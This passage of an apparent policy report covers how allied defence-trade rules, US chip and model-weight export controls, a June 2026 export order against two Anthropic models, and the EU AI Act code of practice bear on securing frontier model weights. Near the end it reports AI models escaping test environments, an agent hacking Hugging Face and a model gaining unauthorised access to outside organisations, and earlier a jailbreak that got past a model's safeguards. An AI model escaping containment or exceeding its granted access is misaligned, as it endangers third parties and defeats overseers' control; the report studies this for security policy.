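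Britain relied more on promises about how it would apply its existing laws. It made them in an exchange of notes with the United States on August 5, 2024, ten days before the American finding. Britain confirmed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Defence Trade Cooperation in Support of AUKUS* (2024) that technical data controlled by the ITAR counts as "protected information" under its National Security Act, an espionage law. Leaking an American firm's unclassified design could therefore be a serious crime in Britain. If a British court or public authority interprets the law differently, Britain must notify the United States within two weeks.

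An allied government could protect American model weights in the same way. Declaring that weights fall under an existing espionage law might take weeks, while passing a new AI security law could take years. The declaration would deter insiders but do little to stop hackers in another country.

### What the exemption covers

The exemption took effect on September 1, 2024. Both parties to a transfer must be eligible, and the transfer must go to or take place within one of the three countries. American firms qualify if they are registered with the State Department and in good standing. British and Australian firms must apply to become "authorised users", and both their own government and the State Department must approve them. Companies complained that the second check was counterproductive, but the department replied that approval by both governments made the vetting comprehensive.

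Even approved firms cannot use the exemption for items on the Excluded Technology List. The list includes many missile technologies, cluster munitions, parts made specially for the F-22 fighter and various classified countermeasures. It also includes design and manufacturing know-how for crewed submarines, although submarines are the main purpose of AUKUS. A researcher quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS Nations Should Exempt More Tech From Trade Controls, Researcher Says* (2025) said that export controls can determine whether an Australian technician may look at submarine technology. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee wanted the list limited to "only a handful of items", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New AUKUS Defense Trade Exemption to Take Effect Sept. 1* (2024).

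Australia expected more than 70% of American defence exports to it under the ITAR to become licence-free, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024). It expected the same for more than 80% of defence-related trade under the Commerce Department's separate rules, and for exports in the other direction that had needed about 900 permits and were worth $5 billion a year. The New Daily (2024) reported that the Commerce Department estimated its licensing requirements for Australia and Britain would fall by 80%, a reduction covering more than US$7.5 billion a year.

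These were forecasts from governments that wanted the change. The best later evidence comes from the US State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final rule of December 30, 2025. The department compared licence requests for the two allies with the list of excluded technologies and found that the list made about 18% ineligible for licence-free transfer. The other 82% could proceed without a licence only if they also met the remaining conditions, such as having an authorised user at the foreign end. By then more than 700 British and Australian entities were authorised users. Even the exclusions had become less of a burden, since requests involving excluded technology took 16.6 days on average.

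The final rule also added an exemption for re-exporting equipment to support the three countries' armed forces, including when they are deployed elsewhere. The State Department kept a ban on using the main exemption for transfers above certain values, saying that the law required it to notify Congress of them. Congress had waived that requirement for exempt transfers 12 days earlier. The law containing the waiver also ordered the department to review the list of excluded items by mid-June 2026, then every year for five years, and to justify each item it added or removed. An AI agreement would need reviews at least this often.

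Checks on users are harder to judge. When a company asked whether approval involved audits, certifications or supply chain reviews, the department answered only that the governments vet users together. Neither the AUKUS law nor the exchange of notes with Britain gives American officials an explicit right to inspect a user's premises. The president can suspend an ally's exemption if the ally's controls are no longer comparable and a substantial change in circumstances threatens vital American interests. Otherwise the exemption lasts 15 years from the date the law was signed and can be renewed for five more.

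### American rules or a fair exchange?

Critics can argue that the United States simply exported its own regulations. An early paper from the United States Studies Centre criticized the "indiscriminate and extraterritorial application" of the ITAR, and the exemption did little to change that. If a British firm makes a product from technical data it received under the exemption, the product falls under American re-export rules. The equivalent for AI would be American control over a new model that a British company built from American weights.

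Companies also argued that if Washington considered the allies' systems comparable, it should accept an Australian or British decision to re-export American technology. The State Department refused, saying that comparable controls help prevent illicit transfers but that approving an export also involves a country's own foreign policy interests. Britain agreed to let the State Department approve British authorised users, but the exchange of notes did not give Britain the same power over American firms.

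The exchange was arguably fair because the allies had asked for easier access to American technology and received it, and their firms can choose whether to become authorised users. Australia also says its new offences protect its own technology as well as its partners'. Requiring a permit to send a design abroad but not to hand it to a foreign visitor was a real gap, regardless of who pointed it out. Another United States Studies Centre paper, *Assessing defence trade control reforms in Australia and the United States*, called the expected finding a significant step but argued that the countries needed to do more to create a limited defence free-trade zone.

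The exchange looks unequal but worthwhile for the allies. They had to meet a standard that Congress wrote, and they accepted because access to the American market and technology was worth it. A government that wants American models in its data centres might accept similar terms, but it would be less willing if it doubted that Washington would keep its commitments.

### Vetting foreign staff in AI labs

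The hardest part of the defence model to apply to AI is its treatment of foreign staff. American clearances generally require citizenship, while frontier developers employ many researchers from abroad. Export controls are slightly less restrictive, because the U.S. Code does not treat permanent residents as foreign persons. A researcher on a temporary work visa still counts as foreign, so showing that person controlled technology could require a licence even inside an American office. (The next section discusses a June 2026 bar on foreign nationals' access to certain models.)

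If developers dismissed everyone who could not get a clearance, they would lose people they need, some of whom might then work for foreign rivals. Citizenship is a poor test of loyalty, since citizens can take bribes or face blackmail too.

Mitch and colleagues propose giving AI developers wider access to government personnel vetting programmes. The government could then share information that employers lack, such as intelligence about an applicant's contacts, without making the whole project classified. They list this as an option for voluntary cooperation, alongside intelligence-sharing and government test attacks. It would not require a new regulator, but they rate the voluntary approach low for security overall because it helps only the firms that take part.

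Existing American rules suggest some ways to vet people without a full clearance. The FBI screens scientists who work with the most dangerous pathogens and does not require them to be citizens, though the law bars some foreign nationals. The ITAR lets an approved foreign company share unclassified defence technology with employees of other nationalities if they sign nondisclosure agreements and the company screens them for substantial ties to countries under American arms restrictions. The company looks at their travel, contacts and allegiances, and nationality alone does not rule anyone out.

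Under the AUKUS exemption, a British or Australian citizen who also has another nationality can receive classified defence items without a separate licence if they work for an eligible organisation and have a clearance, approved by any of the three governments, equivalent to the American "Secret" level. AI developers could similarly accept vetting by a researcher's home government, at least for researchers from close allies. This would not help with the many AI researchers from China, because American officials could hardly rely on Beijing's assurances and would struggle to check a researcher's past there themselves.

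A lab can reduce the problem by reserving the strictest vetting for the few employees who must be able to copy a model's weights. Other researchers still need to know how a model works to improve it. For them, the lab would probably have to combine lighter vetting with limits on which projects each person can see.

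## American export controls on chips and models

The AUKUS exemption went to two close allies whose controls were already similar to American ones. In January 2025, in its last days in office, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule. It applied worldwide and tied large purchases of American AI chips, and the right to hold the weights of the most advanced closed models, to a detailed security standard for data centres. The Trump administration dropped the rule four months later, before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar all foreigners from two of Anthropic's models without notice.

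### Three groups of countries

The United States can set conditions on AI chips because most developers of frontier models depend on chips that American companies design. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had restricted sales to China since October 2022 and to a wider group of countries since October 2023. BIS extended the licence requirement to the whole world in the AI Diffusion Rule, officially the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It then made exceptions that depended mainly on where the buyer was based:

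| Group | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | Usually no licence, if the buyer certified that it would not pass them on | No licence, if the recipient met security conditions |
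| Most other countries, such as India, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the UAE | About 1,700 H100s per buyer a year without a licence; about 50,000 per country under licence up to the end of 2027; many more for approved companies | Normally refused, except at sites belonging to American or partner companies |
| Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran, and also Macau | Normally refused | Normally refused |

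Nvidia's H100 was the standard AI chip when BIS drafted the rule. BIS measured chips by "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, for a score of about 15,800. The national allocation of 790 million therefore equaled about 50,000 H100s.

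BIS chose the 18 partners because their governments had measures to stop advanced technology from leaking and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that suited American interests. It did not assess how well their data centres were guarded. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members, so data centres in Germany faced few limits while those in Poland had to share a national allocation, although both countries are in the EU's single market.

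A country in the middle group had two ways to get more chips. Its government could give Washington assurances about protecting them, and BIS could then raise the national allocation by up to 100%. A company could also apply to become a "validated end user", which required accepting the full security standard and an arrangement between the two governments. An approved company could install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s in a country at the start of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027, more than six times the ordinary allocation for the whole country. BIS set these limits so that approved companies would stay about a year behind the cluster size needed to train the most advanced models.

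American companies that wanted a single approval for data centres around the world also faced limits. They had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside the partner countries and no more than 7% in any one non-partner country. These limits would have restricted the number of large sites in countries where the US government had little influence.

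### A control on model weights

The rule also created the first specific American export control on model weights. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In its technical notes, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimates training operations as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of learned values in the model and D is the amount of training data. Each value needs two operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when the training process works out how to correct it. A model with 1 trillion learned values, trained on 17 trillion tokens of text, would come to just over the threshold:

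6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.02 × 10^26

BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. More closed models would therefore have become exempt as open models improved, which would have partly solved the problem of keeping models in the right category as they age. BIS gave the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy the job of deciding which open model was the best.

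The control also covered foreign developers. If a French company trained a large closed model on chips made with American technology, the weights fell under American export rules even though they had never been in the United States. The company could share them freely within the partner group if the recipient met the security conditions, but it normally needed American permission to send them elsewhere.

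The provision that mattered most to multinational developers let an American company keep its weights in a data centre it ran abroad, for example in Abu Dhabi, if the site met the conditions. An Emirati company could not normally receive the weights, however good its security was. The rule thus spread the standard abroad through American and partner companies, without relying on host countries to adopt it.

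BIS deliberately left two activities uncontrolled. Anyone could use a hosted model over the internet, because users receive its answers but not its weights. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could also give their own foreign employees access to weights without a licence. The government reversed both choices in June 2026 for the two Anthropic models.

### What a data centre had to do

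The security standard fills several pages of the rule. Its main demands were concrete:

- A data centre had to meet the controls that American agencies require of cloud services holding their most sensitive unclassified data. An outside assessor had to confirm this every year.
- It had to give model weights and secret training techniques the highest rating for confidentiality.
- The server area could have no windows. The site needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes.
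- Weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used.
- The operator had to set and enforce a limit on how much data could leave through each connection to the weights. If a thief could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow, carefully reviewed interface there.
- Nobody who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country could enter unescorted. People who had worked for companies from those countries needed extra vetting.
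- The operator needed an insider-threat programme.

A company that wanted validated status also had to disclose investors from embargoed countries, remove Chinese-made AI chips and certain network equipment from its supply chain, and account for its chips twice a year.

The six-month test is strict, because a thief could copy a two-terabyte model in that time at only 127 kilobytes per second. Almost any ordinary network connection is faster, so the operator would have had to restrict nearly all of its connections to meet the test.

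I would put this standard between SL3 and SL4 on RAND's scale, because it covered investors but did not require operators to build the data limits into hardware.

The standard provided for stronger verification than the nuclear agreements, which gave the United States no explicit right to inspect. A validated company had to cooperate with BIS audits of its records and buildings, and if it failed, it could lose its validated status and access to future chips. BIS would still have needed enough inspectors to visit data centres around the world. The outside assessors would have done much of the work, and BIS, unlike Swift, did not let companies use their own staff as assessors.

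But the assessors had to hold American accreditation, and the standard drew on documents from NIST, the National Security Agency and the Pentagon. The Bureau of Industry and Security offered no way for a German or Japanese certificate to count as equivalent. A partner government might reasonably have asked why it had to accept American-accredited assessors in its country for a standard that developers did not have to meet if they kept their weights in the United States.

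The rule also gave little protection against the host government. Companies needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, but the United States' main protection was that a host government that seized them would lose access to new ones.

### Why the rule disappeared

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and until January 2026 for the security conditions on weights. Days before the first deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. A guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, says that BIS told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised to replace it. No data centre had to meet the standard, so there is no evidence on whether it would have worked.

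The department's stated reason was that the rule "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, as quoted in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It also argued that the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. That was a fair complaint about the country groups and the chip caps, but it applied less to the security conditions. The department could have dropped the caps and kept the security conditions. A buyer in Warsaw, for example, might well have preferred guards and audits to a national quota.

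### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration turned to individual deals. During the president's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The United States said that American companies would run the data centres, and that the UAE would bring its security rules closer to American ones and prevent the diversion of chips to forbidden users.

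In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. A GB300 has more than twice the performance of an H100 by the Diffusion Rule's measure. Each approval therefore covered more computing power than the old rule ordinarily allowed for an entire country, though a validated company could have bought still more.

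The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, which BIS would oversee, but its announcement did not list them or say whether they limit how fast weights can leave a Gulf data centre or mainly stop chips from being resold. Preventing resale would not be enough to protect a model, because its weights can be stolen from a site that still has all its chips.

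The two sides can agree on private terms quickly and adapt them to one site, and a thief learns less about the defences. The host country's hiring rules also matter less when American companies run the buildings. But other governments cannot copy a standard they have not seen, or check that a richer or friendlier buyer got the same terms. The department could publish the general requirements, as the Diffusion Rule did, without revealing how any particular site meets them.

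By the end of 2025 the department had not issued the general replacement it had promised. Buyers in the Gulf and many other countries still needed licences for advanced chips under the older controls. The validated end-user programme for data centres, which BIS had opened in October 2024 and the Diffusion Rule had later expanded, also remained. Model weights no longer faced a comparable general control. Just Security noted that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had not been under any export restriction before June 12, 2026.

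### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, a week after President Trump's executive order on voluntary government testing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's models to find and fix software vulnerabilities.

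Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Rasser, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the government acted after a 24-hour scramble.

On Friday, June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter, quoted in News Times (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to any destination worldwide "or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement covered "deemed exports", the legal term for giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access too.

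The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an American official had confirmed the letter.

On June 23 a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government, arguing that Lutnick had no legal authority for the order. Three days later Lutnick partly relented. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed the "diversion risks" and now allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5, which had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed under the order and came back later.

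The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, a regulation on foreign military intelligence, lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports.

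Exporters call such notices "is informed" letters. The department has regularly used them to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, usually without publishing them. Just Security considers this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

A more fundamental question, which the Harvard Law Review calls unsettled, is whether the users had received an export at all. When someone in Paris sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the weights stay in America and only the answer leaves. When BIS wrote the Diffusion Rule, it treated such access as a safe alternative to exporting weights. That makes the 2026 position harder to defend, though an agency may change its mind.

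BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the letter's controls, S&P Global (2026) reported. This was unusual, but Kessler said the law did not require such a review.

### Why the government acted

The government gave very little public explanation. Lutnick did not identify the specific danger in his letter. When the controls ended, he wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

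There is a reasonable case for ordering a halt before investigating. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards. If those safeguards had failed completely, every subscriber would have had a powerful hacking tool. Officials could not have known within a day how serious the flaw was.

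Later findings made the flaw look minor. Anthropic tested the reported requests on other models and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the one piece of attack code. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the safeguards, before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were extremely strong.

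A ban on foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could have used it too, and the order's terms did nothing to stop that. The order protected against American misuse only because Anthropic, which could not tell foreign users from American ones, shut everyone out.

Some observers suspected that the government held a grudge against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply chain risk earlier in the year after the company sought limits on military uses of its models. Rasser thinks an objective observer could conclude that animosity played a part, but argues that the lack of a fair process was a failure whatever the motive. But the government also asked a competitor, OpenAI, to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW, though it did not issue an export order.

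### What Anthropic agreed to

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic accepted a set of security commitments. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also made four broader promises:

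1. Government partners will get early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
2. Anthropic will quickly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
3. It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

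Nearly all of this concerns what users can do with a model. Only the fourth promise might come to include protecting the weights from theft, and Anthropic did not say it would. The United States had used its most drastic export measure on AI so far, but it had not asked for better lab security and had gained no stated improvement, at home or abroad.

### How Europe and Britain took it

Foreign customers lost access through no fault of their own and had no way to regain it themselves. A French bank that had built a service on Fable 5 could not restore its access by hiring guards or passing an audit. It had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the US government.

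*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the cut-off showed allies they could lose access to a frontier model overnight if the United States wished. European leaders met Trump, Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Évian that month. According to RUSI, they did not discuss the directive, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

The stronger response was to plan home-grown technology. The European Commission had just announced a Technological Sovereignty Package, which includes a strategy for open-source tools and a proposed law to expand Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced that they would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

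The directive did not cause these plans, because governments do not draft a legislative package in a few days and Europeans had worried about their dependence on American technology for years. But the cut-off gave supporters of the plans a very good example of that dependence. RUSI doubts that sovereignty over models will bring genuine independence, and a European developer would probably still need American chips.

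New developers in Europe and Britain would have mixed effects on lab security. Frontier models could be stolen from more places, and some of the labs would be new organisations with little experience of state attackers. The US government would also have less say over how they protect their models, unless it controlled their chips or brought back a rule covering foreign weights. But a government that owns or pays for a national model has a more direct reason to guard it than one that only hosts an American copy. British defence contractors also already work under strict rules for classified information.

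Other countries may give up on closed models and build on open-weight ones, where conditions set by a supplier are of no use. RUSI points to Singapore's national programme, which builds on Alibaba's Qwen models, and to Huawei's marketing of DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America.

### When conditions on exports work

A buyer will accept security conditions if American technology, minus the cost of meeting them, is still worth more than the best alternative. Suppose that each year access to American chips is worth $1 billion to a foreign cloud company, meeting the security standard costs $100 million, and the best alternative is worth $600 million (all invented figures). The company accepts, because American chips are still worth $900 million to it after the cost of the standard. The United States could make the standard up to four times as expensive before the company chose the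 alternative.

Now suppose the company fears that Washington might cut it off for reasons it cannot control. If that would cost it the whole year's value, and it puts the chance at p, the American offer is worth:

$1,000 million × (1 − p) − $100 million

At p = 30% this comes to $600 million, no better than the alternative. At 20% the buyer still accepts, but now refuses any standard that costs more than $200 million. Each unexplained cut-off therefore reduces how much security the United States can demand next time, even from buyers who stay.

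The calculation leaves out the time it takes to switch. A country cannot build a frontier model or a chip industry in 18 days, so in the short run nearly everyone will put up with an unreliable supplier. Over five or ten years, countries have more choices. This may explain why the June directive led to plans rather than an immediate break with American developers.

Chips and hosted models also give a supplier different kinds of influence. A chip keeps working after delivery, so the seller has the most influence before shipment, as with reactor fuel. The seller keeps some influence afterward because AI companies need new chips every year or two to keep up. The Diffusion Rule's allocations for validated companies rose almost every quarter, so a company that let its security slip would soon have missed an increase. The supplier of a hosted model can turn off access at any time, but the users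 hold no weights that could be stolen. Cutting them off therefore does little for lab security, except perhaps to stop someone from training a rival model on the hosted model's answers.

A security condition is therefore most useful for foreign data centres that want both the chips and a copy of the weights, because the weights are worth stealing and the operator stands to lose its supply of both. The Diffusion Rule targeted these sites and, whatever its faults, set out in advance what operators had to do, who would check and what they would lose if they failed. The June letter contained none of this, whereas under both the AUKUS law and the FATF's process, governments learn what they must fix and have time to fix it.

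To reassure European customers after the American tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its services in Europe, according to RUSI. Such a promise may make a government hesitate, but it cannot keep a service running while the courts decide, and Anthropic obeyed its order within hours.

Rasser proposes a permanent American agency to review the security of frontier models, with new legal powers for emergencies, proportionate remedies and a path to mutual recognition with allies. The agency could still stop a model when it had good evidence. A requirement to publish the grounds for a cut-off and the steps that would end it would be the most helpful feature for a foreign buyer deciding whether to spend $100 million on an American standard.

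## The European Union: security as a condition of sale

American export controls depend on goods that the United States supplies. The European Union hosts few frontier developers and has less to withhold, but companies everywhere want to sell to its customers. Its main AI law, the AI Act, therefore makes security a condition of selling an advanced model there. The Act applies to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based or keeps the weights.

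The EU's security requirement affects a developer's operations outside Europe more than most product rules affect a manufacturer's. A carmaker can build a separate version for Europe, but a developer that sells the same model everywhere has to secure the weights wherever it stores them, because a thief who copies them in Virginia gets the model that serves customers in Frankfurt.

### Which models the Act covers

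The strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning versatile models whose advanced capabilities could lead to large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. Article 55 requires the providers of these models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. Providers must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, though the Act does not define "adequate".

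The experts who led the drafting of the Act's security guidance assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they urged the Commission to update the threshold, warning that hundreds of models could pass it within a few years. If the Commission doesn't, European officials could spend much of their time on models that are hardly worth stealing.

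### A security goal that each developer sets

The details are in a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published on July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the code. Other providers must show this by other means. The code resembles the IAEA's guidance on nuclear security, which is also voluntary but matters because governments have tied it to something binding.

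Under the Safety and Security chapter, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities, and must cover non-state outsiders, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". The last category could include foreign intelligence services, but the chapter doesn't mention them. A developer that thinks it cannot stop a state could therefore aim for about SL3 on RAND's scale. Developers also set their own criteria for whether the remaining risk of theft is acceptable.

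The duty to protect a model lasts until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so forgotten copies on an old server remain covered.

A model is exempt if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The Diffusion Rule had a similar exemption but had American officials decide which open model was best. The European chapter leaves the comparison to the developer and does not explain how to make it. This could matter for a model that is worse than an open one at most tasks but better at finding software vulnerabilities.

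### How the listed measures compare with RAND's levels

An appendix lists the measures that signatories should take. Here are some of them next to the nearest controls on RAND's scale:

| Subject | Code of practice | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Logging in | Multifactor authentication | The same, at SL1 |
| Copies of weights | A register of every device and location that holds them; alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device | Weights only on servers, at SL2 |
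| Outside security reviews | Required if the developer's own expertise is inadequate | Mandatory at SL2 |
| Staff access | Few people with direct access; security reviews of software that can reach the weights | Access only through software that makes copying hard, at SL3 |
| Insiders | Background checks, training and periodic integrity tests | An insider-threat programme, at SL3 |
| Outgoing data | Limits on output rates, given as one possible method | Limits built into hardware, at SL4 |
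| Investors | No measure | Vetting at SL4 |

The list is closest to SL3, although its rule on outside reviews is weaker than SL2's. It also calls for strong encryption of stored weights and regular searches of data centres for unauthorised people and devices. The chapter treats the model as an insider that might copy itself out of the developer's systems, and calls for running models in isolated environments.

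The appendix has no measure specifically for algorithmic insights. General network security would help protect them, but the rules on encryption, copying and background checks concern the weights. A state trying to steal a training method would face fewer obstacles than one trying to steal a finished model.

Several measures apply only "as appropriate", and a developer may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This flexibility keeps the list useful as technology changes, but outsiders can't easily tell which measures a signatory uses. The drafters recommended reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. By comparison, Swift updates its security controls for banks every year.

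Before selling a model, a signatory must send a report on its Security Goal and defences to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must explain how far the defences follow guidance such as RAND's, and include any available outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows. For its most capable models, the signatory must normally update the report at least every six months. The signatory may black out passages only if national security laws require it. An American developer that reached SL5 with help from intelligence agencies might therefore be unable to tell the AI Office how it did so.

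### Who signed

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 full signatories to the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The list also lacks the UAE's G42, South Korea's Naver, and China's Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

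Companies that refuse to sign are still subject to the Act if they sell in Europe. Even if a developer of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, did sign, its security commitment would end once it published the weights.

### What the AI Office can do

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone until August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026), so the percentage applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million. The AI Office can also restrict a model's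 sale in the EU or have the model withdrawn or recalled.

A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, which concern particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

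The invented company from the first section refused to spend $30 million a year on securing a foreign site because it expected to save only $18 million. If its worldwide turnover were $2 billion, the maximum fine would be $60 million, and the company would have to expect at least a 20% chance of the full fine each year to make up the $12 million difference. If it made a profit of $240 million a year in Europe, a 5% chance each year of losing a year's European profit would be enough.

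Exclusion from the market is therefore the stronger threat, but the Commission will hesitate to use it because European customers would lose access to the model. Those customers learned how disruptive that can be from the American cut-off in June.

### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model. This is a rare case of a regulator using legal powers to ask foreign developers about theft. Virkkunen did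 not name the companies and said that some providers had not received a request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

Since then, public attention has shifted to models that broke out of their test environments. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier, who said on September 11 that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and raised the possibility of a model recall. By October 9 the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). An OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*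 (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of Euronews reporting.

Some defences against model theft also apply to these incidents, although no model was stolen. A test environment that cannot contain a model may also fail to stop it from copying out its own weights.

The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). If a large signatory can fail to report such an incident, the AI Office may not hear promptly about a stolen model either. The enforcement made public so far consists of questions and warnings, with no fine or recall.

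### Has European law changed Anthropic's security?

Anthropic is a good test case because it sells worldwide, signed the code and had a public security policy before the AI Act became law. That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, first appeared in September 2023. It sets "capability thresholds", and when a model reaches one, Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, including its protection of the model's weights.

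In May 2025, two months before the Commission published the final code, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards for a new model, including limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic was following its own policy, which already required stronger security as its models improved. European law may also have had some influence, since drafts of the code were already circulating.

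Company practice also influenced the European code. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, dates the first such company policy to 2023. The code later asked every signatory for a similar framework, turning what leading companies were already doing into a way to comply with the law.

The paperwork has changed, since Anthropic now has to report on its security to a foreign regulator. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how a company can satisfy several laws with one document. METR wrote the August version mainly around the European code and expanded it in November to cover SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. In one example, the developer must reach SL3 before developing a model that can solve half of the hacking challenges that take a typical human expert eight hours.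 METR chose this threshold itself and warned that its example safeguards might not be sufficient.

Paperwork can still make security harder to weaken. A company can drop a purely voluntary limit on outgoing data when it slows research, but a signatory that does so has to keep its report to the AI Office accurate and explain why its remaining defences are adequate. There is still no public evidence that the Act made Anthropic or any other developer improve its security. Such evidence would probably require independent assessments from before and after the law.

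### Developers outside the United States

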